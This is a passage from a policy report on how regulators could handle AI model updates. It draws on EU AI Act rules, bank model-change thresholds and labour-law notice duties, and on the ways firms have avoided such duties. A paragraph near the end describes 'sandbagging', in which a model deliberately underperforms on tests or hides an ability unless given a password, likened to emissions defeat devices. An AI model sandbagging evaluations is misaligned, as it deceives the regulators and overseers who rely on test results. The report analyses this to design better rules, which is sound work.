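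None of this applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in mid-2026. CERRE suggests borrowing the method of the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification in much the same way. Under that draft, the main consideration for a software update is whether it brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.

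### A hiring tool with a new model underneath

CERRE describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The tool relies on a general-purpose model, which the vendor later replaces with a newer version. The replacement significantly changes how accurately the tool predicts who will suit the job. The intended purpose is still to rank applicants, so the legal question is whether the vendor's first assessment covered the replacement.

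Suppose the vendor runs 1,000 old applications from men and 1,000 from women through both versions. The old version shortlists 200 men and 190 women, while the new one shortlists 220 men and 150 women. The gap between the shortlisting rates for men and women has grown from one percentage point to seven. If the vendor's assessment allowed a new model only when the gap stayed below two points, the new version falls outside the plan. Because the change also affects the tool's compliance with the Act's requirements on bias, the tool needs a new assessment.

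If the assessment merely stated that the vendor "may replace the underlying model with a newer one", the change should not count as planned. The Blue Guide's test is whether the vendor foresaw the change in performance in its first risk assessment, and this vendor foresaw a replacement but never assessed one that treated women worse. Until the Commission publishes its guidelines or a court decides a case, a vendor can still argue that it planned the change.

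A vendor whose software uses an alias may not have chosen the new model. The Act requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. But CERRE finds no direct duty on a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A careful vendor would use a snapshot and write into the contract how much warning the AI company must give before retiring that snapshot.

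It is also unclear who would have to carry out the new assessment. Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If this applied to an AI company that updated its own model for all its customers, the company could become the provider of thousands of tools it does not know about. The sensible reading is that the duty stays with the vendor, which knows what the tool is for but can carry out the assessment only if it learns of the update.

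### What counts as the same system

The test for a substantial modification compares a system with its earlier version, which is difficult if nobody has defined the system precisely. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines a program that sorts emergency department patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds limits on unequal treatment by age and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays the same, so the provider insists that it is the same system. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the program now gives different patients the same explanation.

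Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same as long as its function, the standards it must meet and the degree to which it meets them do not change. In his example, the new limits and explanations changed the standards, so the system would count as new unless the provider had planned for them. This is a better test than accuracy alone, but it combines the results on all the standards into a single level of trustworthiness, which could hide a loss in fairness just as an average can. His recommendation that providers state the intended purpose precisely enough to test is useful even if one rejects his theory of identity.

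Even an update to a well-defined system can change how another system behaves. In a CERRE example, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of an operation, and a second program uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about the patient afterwards. The first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The second program, though unchanged, now receives risk scores that its maker never tested it on, so it may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. To prevent this, the first provider would at least have to warn the hospital of any change in how its scores are distributed.

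AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases, are a harder case. An agent may store memories between sessions or find new ways to combine its tools, so its behaviour can change while its weights and prompt stay the same. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Blue Guide's test suits a separate event such as a software patch, whereas an agent can change continuously. A provider may therefore be unable to date the modification.

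They recommend that the provider regularly save the agent's list of tools, its memory and the policies that govern it, and compare its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. If the difference passes a set level, the provider would decide whether it amounts to a substantial modification. This turns continuous change into a series of versions that a rule can apply to. However, the provider must store and replay the memory of every agent it monitors, which may include personal data that privacy law requires it to delete.

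Nannini and colleagues also conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents in the EU if nobody can trace how the agents' behaviour drifts, because the providers could not show that the agents still meet the Act's requirements. They wrote this in April 2026, before the postponement, so the conclusion would apply to hiring agents only from December 2027. The reasoning is sound for plans that allow an agent to change within certain limits, since the provider has to be able to tell when the agent exceeds them.

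### Three classes of change for bank models

EU rules for banks sort model changes into classes beforehand, so a bank does not need a separate plan for each change. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to estimate the risk of its loans and therefore how much capital it must hold. A model that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014, what a bank must do when it changes a model depends partly on how far the change reduces its risk-weighted exposures, which are its loans adjusted for risk.

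| Reduction in risk-weighted exposures | Duty |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 per cent of the bank's total for credit risk, or at least 15 per cent for the loans the model covers | Approval before use |
| At least 5 per cent for the loans the model covers | Notice at least two months before use |
| Anything smaller | Notice afterwards, at least once a year |

These figures date from 2014, and the EU revised its wider capital rules in 2024, so a bank would have to check the regulation for later amendments. Some kinds of change, such as a new definition of when a borrower is in default, need approval whatever their numerical effect. A bank may not split a material change into several smaller ones, and if it is unsure which class a change belongs to, it must choose the stricter one.

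Suppose a bank has risk-weighted exposures of €100 billion, of which €1 billion comes from loans to small farms. A new farm model cuts that €1 billion by a fifth. The bank's total falls by 0.2 per cent, but the change needs approval because it exceeds the 15 per cent threshold for the loans the model covers. The Canadian labour board that divided layoffs by a company's whole workforce had no second measure for the part affected. A rule for AI updates could likewise set one threshold for all requests and another for each listed use.

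Supervisors eventually hear about even the smallest changes and can check whether the bank classified them correctly. Under the AI Act, a provider does not have to report a change it treats as planned, so an authority is less likely to notice a mistake.

The numerical test is harder to copy for AI models. Bank supervisors worry mainly that a model will make capital too low, so the regulation counts only reductions. With an AI model, a change in either direction can cause harm. Refusing more questions about medicines may fail patients who need an answer, while refusing fewer may help someone take an overdose. A threshold for refusals should therefore count both increases and decreases.

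### Plans for general-purpose models

The FDA can judge a plan because a medical device has a stated purpose for which the manufacturer can define success. Nobody can list everything people do with a general-purpose model. As CERRE points out, systems built on such models usually have no initial conformity assessment that fixes a purpose, so there is no assessed baseline to compare a later version with. A plan could still cover some of the changes developers make.

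The easiest changes to approve in advance are those meant to keep the model's behaviour the same, such as moving it to new chips or storing its weights at a lower precision. The company could promise that results on every listed use will stay within the old version's normal variation. It would have to keep testing after the change, because faults like those in Claude's servers in 2025 may appear only on some machines or under some conditions.

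A plan could also cover a change in behaviour if it states the intended effect and limits any other changes. Suppose a model refuses 12 per cent of harmless chemistry questions. The company plans further training to reduce this to about 6 per cent, and promises that no other listed result will move by more than two percentage points from the evaluated version. If the new version refuses only 5 per cent but agrees with false statements ten percentage points more often, the plan would not cover it. A new tool, such as the ability to make payments, should always fall outside the plan, as a new intended use does for a medical device.

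A plan would not protect uses that nobody listed. A plan based on OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 would have let through the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A plan can reduce this risk by suspending the exemption whenever, say, two experienced testers report that the model's manner has changed.

### Plans that cover everything

Companies have a reason to write broad plans, because each change they include avoids a later review. CERRE notes that providers of high-risk systems can choose strategically how widely to define the first assessment. A sentence such as "the provider may retrain the model to improve its helpfulness, accuracy and safety" would cover almost any update a company is likely to make, so a regulator who accepted it would review almost none of them.

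The FDA can resist this because it reviews the plan first. If a manufacturer does not fix the plan's faults, the FDA can still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The manufacturer can then sell the device but must return to the FDA for each significant change. In the EU, a company that assesses its own hiring tool does not have to satisfy an outside reviewer.

To test a plan's breadth, a regulator could ask the company to list its updates from the previous two years, including any it had withdrawn, and show which ones the plan would have exempted from notice and review. If a plan for ChatGPT would have exempted the April 2025 update, its criteria are too weak. A plan that would have exempted all 40 of a company's updates, including three the company later reversed, is probably too broad. This test would not catch a new kind of failure, but it needs only records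 that a careful company should already keep.

Even a narrow plan can allow many small changes that add up to a large one. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it wants the AI Office to weigh the extra work. Checking against a fixed baseline would keep that work modest. An expiry date on the plan would also help, because people find new uses for a general-purpose model and a list of important uses becomes outdated.

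The case for approving changes in advance is strongest when delay does harm. A company that has found a way to stop its model giving dangerous medical advice should not have to wait months to use it. CERRE warns that if too many changes count as substantial, companies may leave their systems unimproved to avoid the paperwork. Setting criteria before training also makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result when the release date is close.

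The case against advance approval is that a reviewer who reads a plan sees the method and the tests but not the resulting model, and Choi and colleagues' results show how much that model can vary. For a device with one purpose and a good test, the remaining uncertainty may be small enough to accept. It is larger for a general-purpose model, so a plan for one should exempt fewer kinds of change, and users should still be able to find out that an exempt change has happened.

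## How firms have avoided giving notice

Laws on redundancies and workplace technology have had thresholds for decades, and employers long ago found ways to stay under them, such as writing a vague plan to avoid review. Some of these tactics are legal and harmless, some are illegal, and many are hard to classify.

### Planning, evasion and avoision

Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct that falls between lawful planning and evasion. An employer who cuts eight jobs instead of twelve because twelve would require a consultation is planning lawfully, while one who cuts twelve and reports eight is evading the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) counts conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's purpose, and costs the firm less than ordinary compliance would.

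When the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The resulting plants had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified. Likewise, if a rule covers only some methods of changing an AI model, the easiest way to avoid it is to get the same effect with a method it doesn't cover.

Yew and colleagues sort avoision under the EU AI Act by what a firm gains. A firm may try to escape the Act altogether, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties. Firms are motivated partly by cost, and the paper cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Because the Act was new, Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of it and relied heavily on examples from other fields. They also accept that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions.

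### Agreeing that the rule does not apply

The Canada Labour Code lets an employer and a union switch off its rules on technological change. According to the Government of Canada's text of section 51(2), this can happen in three ways:

- The employer gives written notice of the change early enough for the union to raise it when they negotiate the collective agreement.
- The agreement contains a procedure for negotiating and finally settling the effects of a change while the agreement is in force.
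- The agreement contains provisions "intended to assist" employees to adjust, and states that the Code's sections on notice and bargaining do not apply.

The first two give workers something comparable to what they lose. The third has no minimum, so an employer could argue that promising two days of retraining was enough.

The Canadian Labour Congress worried in 1972 that some of the new law's provisions were "in effect, escape hatches". Peirce reports that Marc Lapointe, who chaired the federal labour board, later gave the opt-outs as one reason unions brought so few cases. Peirce himself thought the opt-outs discouraged serious bargaining. Among agreements covering at least 500 workers, the share with a clause on advance notice rose only from 27.4 per cent in 1972 to 28.5 per cent in 1978.

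That figure covers the whole country, including provinces that had no such law, so it cannot measure the effect of the opt-outs. Unions also rarely raised the subject. In a survey of about 1,000 establishments, four-fifths of the unionised ones had introduced new technology within five years, but only 46 per cent had negotiated over it. Unions asked for advance notice in 31 cases and won it in 19.

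Saskatchewan allowed an opt-out only if the agreement had its own procedure for negotiating and settling disputes, while British Columbia allowed none. As of April 1987, British Columbia's law required every agreement to include a way of resolving disputes over technological change, and the labour minister could write one for parties who had left it out. When the pulp company Eurocan tried to contract out of these rules, the provincial board held in 1983 that the attempt had no effect.

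A ban on opting out of notice has a drawback, because a union might reasonably give up notice in return for higher pay. That argument depends on the union being able to refuse the deal, but a chatbot user can only accept the terms or go elsewhere.

### Splitting a change over time

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. At most sites, a mass layoff means that at least 50 people, and at least a third of the staff, lose their jobs within 30 days. If an employer dismissed 30 people from a site of 150 on 1 March and another 30 on 15 April, neither group would reach 50.

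To prevent this, the Act adds together groups at the same site that lose their jobs within a 90-day period. The two groups come to 60 people, or 40 per cent of the staff, so both were entitled to notice. The employer can avoid this result only by showing that the layoffs had separate and distinct causes and were not an attempt to evade the Act. The burden of proof therefore falls on the employer, which knows why it made the cuts. An employer who waits more than 90 days between groups still avoids the rule.

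France also adds up redundancies over time, but the total affects only later redundancies. Service-Public's *Job Protection Plan (PSE)* explains that in a company with at least 50 employees, ten or more economic dismissals within 30 days oblige the employer to draw up a plan to limit job losses and find people other work. Under Article L1233-26 of the labour code, in a translation by French Business Law, an employer who stays below that rate but makes more than ten people redundant over three months must follow the stricter rules for any redundancy in the next three months. An employer who dismisses four people a month from January to March has dismissed twelve, so even one more dismissal in April falls under those rules. The twelve people already dismissed gain nothing from the stricter rules, whereas under the American rule the earlier group can claim too. A second French article has a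 similar rule for employers who pass 18 redundancies in a calendar year.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2003 that employers had given notice for only about a third of the closures and mass layoffs in 2001 that appeared to fall under the WARN Act. The estimate does not show how many of the employers that gave no notice had split their layoffs. Some had probably misunderstood the arithmetic, which the auditors found confusing. The Labor Department cannot enforce the Act, so workers who receive no notice have to sue.

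### Counting by small units

British law requires an employer to consult before making 20 or more people redundant "at one establishment" within 90 days. When the retail chains Woolworths and Ethel Austin collapsed, in 2008 and 2010, their administrators closed hundreds of shops. Employment tribunals awarded compensation for the lack of consultation to staff in the larger shops. About 4,400 people who had worked in shops with fewer than 20 employees received nothing, because each shop counted as a separate establishment.

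Their union, USDAW, won on appeal in 2013, when a judge decided to disregard the words "at one establishment". The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view in April 2015. It held that an establishment is the unit to which workers are assigned, which could be a single shop, and that the EU directive did not require employers to add shops together. The court was concerned that otherwise the dismissal of one person in one town might count as a collective redundancy because of dismissals elsewhere.

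Woolworths had not opened small shops to avoid consulting anyone, so this was not avoision. But the ruling let any employer with many small sites count redundancies at each site separately. The Employment Rights Act 2025 partly reverses this by providing for a second threshold, based on redundancies across the whole business, which ministers will set by regulation.

The Manitoba Pool Elevators workers lost because the labour board used too large a unit, while the shop workers lost because the courts used a small one. Employers can more easily stay below a threshold set as a share of the workforce by counting across the whole firm, and below one set as a fixed number by counting each site separately. A rule can close both gaps by including both kinds of threshold.

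### Staying just under a line

French companies take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including some on accounting, profit-sharing and dealings with staff representatives. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) reports that a conspicuous number of French firms had exactly 49 employees. It models the rules as a one-off cost on first reaching 50 and a payroll tax in every later period. On this view, firms respond to the threshold by hiring fewer people, which is lawful even if it is bad for the economy.

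Later research suggested that many of these firms were larger than they declared. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* found the peak at 49 in tax documents, where employers declare their own headcount, but not in figures rebuilt from the social security records of individual workers. The study concluded that a large proportion of employers manipulate the number they declare. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion in a policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, which the Institut des politiques publiques published as *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*. They call for more direct checks on compliance and advise caution about studies that estimate the cost of the rules by assuming that firms obey them.

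Some of the difference could come from honest confusion about whom to count. In March 2026, France's highest court for employment cases, the Cour de cassation, ruled that workers seconded from another company count towards the 50 if they have worked on site for at least a year, according to Flichy Grangé's *Inclusion of seconded employees in the calculation of workforce thresholds* (2026).

A number just below a threshold does not by itself prove that a firm was avoiding the rules. In October 2024, the video news company Konbini told its works council, the elected body that represents employees, that it planned nine redundancies, one short of the ten that would have triggered stricter rules. Nobody showed that it chose nine to avoid those rules. The nine made up 7 per cent of all staff, and eight of them were journalists, a quarter of the newsroom. The council voted to bring in an expert,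 and Konbini challenged the vote in court. Under the stricter rules, the council could have had an expert on the redundancies themselves. The Cour de cassation held in its *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) that the dispute over the expert had not stopped the one-month period for the council's opinion from running.

### Calling it a pilot

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before introducing new technology. The council's opinion is not binding, but the employer has to wait for it, and the obvious way to start sooner is to run a trial.

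A company near Paris told its works council in January 2024 that it planned to deploy several applications that used AI. The council repeatedly asked for a consultation, but the company answered that it only had to inform the council. According to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, an account by the law firm CMS, the council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the council sued again because staff were already using the tools. The company replied that it was still testing them.

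On 14 February 2025, the court in Nanterre suspended the applications until the consultation ended. It found that the "pilot phase" was a first stage of deployment because all the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a journal of employment law, explains that an employer may still run a real trial without consulting, for instance to compare several products before choosing one. The number of employees involved appears to have strongly influenced the judge. The journal also describes a Paris ruling of January 2024 that drew the same distinction. In that case, the employer had called its time-recording platform a temporary experiment but had already decided to introduce a new system of that kind.

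French judges have since decided several such cases, most of them in urgent proceedings where the council must show an obvious breach of the law.

| Ruling | What the employer introduced | Was consultation required first? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, January 2024 | Trial of a platform for recording time spent on tasks | Yes |
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several AI applications in a "pilot phase" | Yes |
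| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI tools at a press group | Yes |
| Paris, September 2025 | New version of a staff chatbot | No |
| Paris, September 2025 | Platform for using generative AI | Yes |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Replacement software for managing skills | Yes |
| Paris, February 2026 | Four-month trial of Copilot 365 | No |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | AI tools for journalists | Yes |

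According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the Créteil judge was the first to treat an AI tool expressly as a "new technology". Employers had disputed this. The journalists' union SNJ recounts that the management of the publisher Infopro Digital told its works councils that generative AI was not a new technology, and that a court ordered it to switch the tools off. The Paris Court of Appeal later read the phrase broadly. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. It did not matter to the court that some employees had already been using AI on their own initiative.

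In the Copilot case, by contrast, the judge did not require consultation, because Microsoft's assistant was on a four-month trial with volunteers and the judge thought its effect on working conditions was very limited, since it was not tied to particular tasks or jobs. The council had argued only that the trial was an important change to working conditions, not that it introduced new technology, which is a separate ground. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* welcomes the ruling but accepts that a council could demand consultation if a trial continued until the outcome was settled.

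These decisions give a workable test for a pilot. A pilot has an end date, a limited group of users who can decline, and a decision the company has not yet made.

### A new version of the old tool

Two of the French cases are close to a model update, because the employer was replacing software that staff already used.

In November 2022, the broadcaster France Télévisions began using a chatbot called Raiponse to answer employees' questions about pay, leave and similar matters. In March 2025 it released version 2, which replaced the chatbot's older language-processing software with a large language model. The works council, which had been consulted on the first version, wanted to be consulted on the second. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris ruled against the council in its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025). It reasoned that version 2 only added topics and documents, and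 that wrong answers were not a new risk because the old version had been right only about 85 per cent of the time.

The court's reasoning is weak. The court had itself listed new functions such as summarising, translating and drafting text, and a language model can produce a rule that appears in none of its documents. An employee who gives up a right because of a fluent wrong answer is worse off than one whose question the old chatbot could not interpret. The council's case was weak too, because it had not specified how the new functions would affect staff. France Télévisions also made an argument that many AI customers will recognise. It had nothing to go back to, because the supplier had stopped maintaining version 1 on 28 February.

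In the same order, the court suspended the deployment of MedIAGen, a generative AI platform, although about 800 employees had been using it since 2024. Nobody had consulted the council about it. Raiponse avoided suspension because of its old name and the earlier consultation.

The engineering company CS Group was bringing in two programs to replace one that two of its business units used for recording employees' skills. It argued that this introduced nothing new because the old program already used AI. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, in its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), agreed that the old program used AI and found that the known functions of the new ones did not go substantially further. It still ordered a consultation, because the new programs would reach all employees and managers would use the data in annual appraisals for the first time.

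The judge compared what the software would do to people before and after the change, and did not treat the similarity of the technology as decisive. This is the better approach for model updates.

French law also imposes a weaker duty, which employers cannot avoid by what they call a change. Article L. 2312-38 of the labour code, quoted in the same order, requires an employer to inform the works council before introducing automated processing for managing staff, and about "any modification" of it. The duty applies however small the modification is, but the employer only has to inform the council, unless the software can monitor employees.

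### Paying instead of consulting

On 17 March 2022, P&O Ferries dismissed 786 seafarers without warning, many by recorded video message, and replaced them with cheaper agency crews. A week later its chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, told Members of Parliament that the company had been required to consult the unions and "chose not to". He said no union could have accepted the plan. The company offered compensation totalling about £36.5 million, or about £46,000 a person, and nearly everyone accepted. That August, the Insolvency Service decided not to bring a criminal prosecution.

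P&O openly broke the law, rather than using a loophole, after working out what that would cost. At the time, a tribunal could award each employee up to 90 days' pay if their employer failed to consult. An employer that adds that sum to its offer has in effect paid to avoid the duty. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum to 180 days' pay, but a company that expects to save more than that can still choose to pay it.

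An order to stop is harder for a firm to treat as a business expense than a fine is. The French judges suspended the software, and the Canadian federal board can halt a change and reinstate workers. But an order's force depends on the penalty for ignoring it. CS Group faced €500 a day for failing to open a consultation and another €500 a day for failing to suspend the software, each for at most 90 days. Ignoring both orders would have cost up to €90,000 under those terms, which a company of 2,241 employees might have been able to afford.

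### The same tactics in model updates

No general rule yet requires AI companies to tell users about material updates, so companies have had none to avoid. Several practices that would make such a rule easy to avoid are already in use, though perhaps for unrelated reasons.

| Tactic | Form it could take with a model update | Evidence among AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting out | Terms that reserve a right to change the service | The terms exist; their use against a notice rule is only possible |
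| Splitting | Many small updates, each below the threshold | Frequent small updates are documented; splitting to avoid a duty is not |
| Small units | Separate counts for the app, the API and each model | Only possible |
| Staying under a line | Selective tests, or a model trained to score low | Shown in research; not documented as a way to avoid notice |
| Calling it a pilot | "Preview" or "experimental" releases | Documented for a safety report |
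| Old name for a new tool | An alias that moves to a new model | Documented, often with a public log |
| Changing the method | A new prompt or filter instead of retraining | Such changes are documented; the motive is not |
| Paying | Accepting a fine to avoid delay | Only possible |

**Preview labels.** In the best-documented case, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a safety report. TechCrunch reported that Google considered the release "experimental" and intended to publish the report when the model became generally available. Anyone with a Google account could already use it. Google published a first report in mid-April, so the delay was short. The release was not a pilot under the test from the French cases, because the group of users was not limited. A rule for AI updates could count a release as a deployment once it reaches the general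 public or a set number of users, whatever the company calls it.

**Small updates.** DeepSeek often moved its "deepseek-chat" alias to a new model, but it logged every move, so the changes were not hidden. If a company split a large change into small updates, a regulator could copy the ban on splitting in the bank rules, but someone would have to decide whether the updates were really one change. The American rule for layoffs is easier to apply because it counts all layoffs within a set period together unless the employer proves they were unrelated. An AI rule has less reason to allow that defence, since even unrelated updates can add up to a different product for users. A rule that compared each new version with the last fully evaluated one would not require anyone to decide whether the updates were related.

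Yew and colleagues give an example of a change moved into the system layer. A firm that uses another company's high-risk AI system might steer the model with written prompts rather than fine-tune it, to avoid becoming the system's provider through a "substantial modification". The firm could then argue that it had not modified the system enough to count, even if fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

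The argument is weaker than it looks for high-risk systems, because an unplanned prompt can affect compliance or alter the intended purpose, just as retraining can. A firm that told a hiring tool to rank applicants by personality would struggle to call the change minor just because it was made with a prompt. The argument would work better under the European Commission's one-third rule, since a prompt uses no training compute. It also worked for Canada Post, whose reprogrammed sorting machines did not count as new equipment.

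AI companies change prompts and filters all the time, but nobody has shown that one chose a prompt in order to avoid a duty.

The Raiponse ruling suggests that a company could defend moving an alias to a new model by saying that regulators had already reviewed the product and that this was only its next version. Regulators can address this by attaching any approval to a snapshot and its configuration rather than to a product name. Companies can also use a label to justify skipping a safety report, as OpenAI did when it said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

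If the threshold for notice is based on test results, a company has a reason to choose tests on which its update changes little. Yew and colleagues call this "benchmark shopping". A more serious possibility is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms when tested. Researchers have trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Yew and colleagues compare sandbagging to the devices that Volkswagen fitted to its cars to reduce emissions during official tests. A company that used sandbagging to avoid notice would be evading the rule by deceiving the regulator. Benchmark shopping is harder to punish, but a regulator can prevent most of it by choosing the tests.

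A company can avoid a notice threshold by counting the people affected in each product separately. Suppose a rule requires notice when an update seriously affects 10,000 people. A company offers the same model through an app, a website, an API and two business products, and a new filter seriously affects 6,000 users of each. No single product reaches the threshold, although 30,000 people are affected. The rule should count everyone affected by the same change, as Britain now intends to do with redundancies. Each product would still need its own check, since a change may affect only one of them.

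Online services commonly reserve a right in their terms of service to change what they offer, and OpenAI's terms have long allowed it to update its services from time to time. Such a clause reasonably describes how the product works, but a company could also use it to avoid giving notice. Because consumers cannot negotiate these terms, a rule-maker should follow British Columbia and give a consumer's waiver of notice no effect, however clearly the company words it. The rule could let a large business that wants every improvement immediately waive advance notice, provided it can still see what changed.

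**Fines.** The fine for a first violation of New York's frontier AI law is at most $1 million, while the smallest company that the law treats as a large developer takes in about $1.4 million a day. If such a company would lose a week's advantage over a rival by waiting for a review, the fine alone might not persuade it to wait. Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, which Yew and colleagues think gives firms good reason to obey the letter of the law. Firms may therefore turn to avoision more often and openly defy the law less often.

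### Innocent reasons for the same patterns

Most small updates have an ordinary explanation. Software teams often release each change as soon as it is ready, because a fault is easier to find among three new lines of code than among 3,000. They also release a change to a few users first, so that a mistake harms fewer people. Both practices are good engineering, though a suspicious regulator could mistake them for splitting an update to avoid notice and running a sham pilot. A rule that treated every series of small releases as avoidance would push companies towards large, infrequent updates, in which several changes can go wrong together.

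Security fixes are another source of small changes. When someone finds wording that gets round a model's safeguards, the company may adjust a filter the same day, and again when users find a variation. Attackers would learn from advance notice what still worked, so the company has a good reason to delay publishing the details, though not to leave the change out of its records. Companies could abuse an exemption for security fixes, since almost any tightening of a filter can pass for one. Requiring them to disclose the details after a set period would limit that abuse.

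The same pattern of updates can be innocent or deliberate, so a regulator should rarely need to prove motive. It can add up changes over a period, count them across products and test the whole service, and these methods work equally well whether or not the company meant to avoid giving notice. Motive matters more in setting the penalty, and the company's release history is useful evidence of it. A company that had released weekly updates for two years before the rule began can more easily answer a charge of splitting updates to avoid notice than one that broke up its quarterly releases a month after the rule took effect.

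A regulator could also look for a cluster of AI updates just below the notice threshold, like the peak at 49 employees. Suppose companies must give notice when an update changes more than 5 per cent of outcomes on a standard test. If they report 60 updates between 4 and 5 per cent and only six between 5 and 6, the threshold is affecting the results. Companies may have made their updates less disruptive, which would mean the rule had worked, or they may have rerun the test until it gave a lower figure. The French researchers separated real size from reported size by using records that employers had not filled in themselves. The regulator could similarly rerun the test on a sample of the 60 updates.

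## What each trigger should require: a record, notice, re-evaluation or consultation

A company has more reason to hide an update, or split it into smaller ones, when crossing a threshold brings heavy duties. It gains almost nothing by disguising an update that only requires a line in a public log, but it may gain a great deal if it would otherwise have to wait three months. A rule-maker can weaken this incentive by giving each duty its own threshold, as Canada's federal labour law does.

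### Separate thresholds for notice and bargaining

The Canada Labour Code requires notice of a change likely to affect a significant number of employees, for better or worse, but lets the union reopen bargaining only when the effect is likely to be substantial and adverse. The Government of Canada's text of sections 52 to 55 links these thresholds in four steps:

1. The employer gives written notice at least 120 days before the change. If the union asks, the employer must also supply a detailed description, its reasons and the names of the employees likely to feel the effects first.
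2. The union has 30 days from receiving the notice to ask the board for permission to bargain.
3. Once the union has applied, the employer may not make the change until the board decides.
4. If the board refuses permission, the employer can go ahead. If the board grants it, the employer must wait until the two sides reach an agreement or complete the steps that the Code requires before a strike or lockout.

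Suppose a bank gives notice on 1 March of a change planned for 29 June, 120 days later. The union must apply by 31 March, which leaves the board 90 days to decide. If the board refuses the application within that time, the review doesn't delay the change, because it took place during the notice period. An AI company could likewise finish its safety tests while business customers try out the new version.

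The Code also gives employers a reason to notify the union in doubtful cases. When the board finds that an employer wrongly failed to give notice, the board's order counts as the notice, and the board must also let the union bargain. The union no longer has to show that the effect is substantial and adverse, so an employer who conceals a fairly small change may have to bargain over it. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that concealed a new filter would have to do a full re-evaluation, even if disclosing the filter would have required only notice.

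The Code's time limit for complaints would work less well for AI users. A union has 30 days to complain, counted from when it learned of the breach or when the board thinks it should have known, whichever came first. Workers can usually see a new machine, but people outside an AI company may need months to detect an unannounced update. For AI, the limit should run from the day the company publishes a record of the change.

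British Columbia's law for provincial government employees shows the risk of using one threshold for every duty. Under the Government of British Columbia's *Public Service Labour Relations Act* (1996), a technological change counts only if it "significantly decreases the number of employees". The government must then give notice, and bargaining must begin within 14 days. If the two sides have not agreed by the time the change is fully in place, the union can have the whole collective agreement declared terminated. A bargaining duty with such consequences needs a high threshold, but the Act applies the same threshold to notice. The government therefore does not have to give notice of a new program that transforms every clerk's work but eliminates few jobs.

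### Four days short at Signal Industries

Rules with several steps have several deadlines, and an employer can meet all but one. Signal Industries, a sign maker, decided to close its plant in Regina, Saskatchewan, and serve its customers there from Edmonton, Alberta. According to MLT Aikins, the company gave the union more than 100 days' notice of the closure, when the law required 90. It also bargained in good faith over a plan to help the workers, although it did not accept that the law covered the closure.

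The union's notice to bargain started a further waiting period. The company could not close the plant until one of three things happened:

- The two sides agreed on a plan.
- The talks failed and somebody notified the labour minister.
- Ninety days passed.

The talks failed, and nobody notified the minister. The company closed the plant on its original date, 86 days after the notice to bargain. In 2019 the provincial labour board found that the company had committed an unfair labour practice, which it could have avoided by sending the minister a letter or waiting four more days.

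MLT Aikins mentions no penalty, and the board accepted that the company was entitled to close the plant. The breach still led to a legal dispute and a finding against an employer that had met most of its duties. A firm rarely closes a plant, but an AI company may update its models every week. If it makes 200 updates a year, each with three deadlines, and meets 99 per cent of the deadlines, it will still miss six. A rule-maker should therefore reserve procedures with several steps for a few important updates, and set lower penalties for a late form than for a concealed change.

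Under the board's reasoning, Signal Industries owed the union notice because it moved the work elsewhere, and would have owed none if it had simply abandoned its Regina customers. A rule for AI should not copy this distinction, because a customer whose model disappears without a replacement needs a warning at least as much as one whose requests go to a different model.

### A separate duty for each trigger

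In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall proposed three triggers for AI updates, each of which would start a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in test scores, a significant change in refusals or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | A large enough shift in the answers to a big, fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation |
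| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

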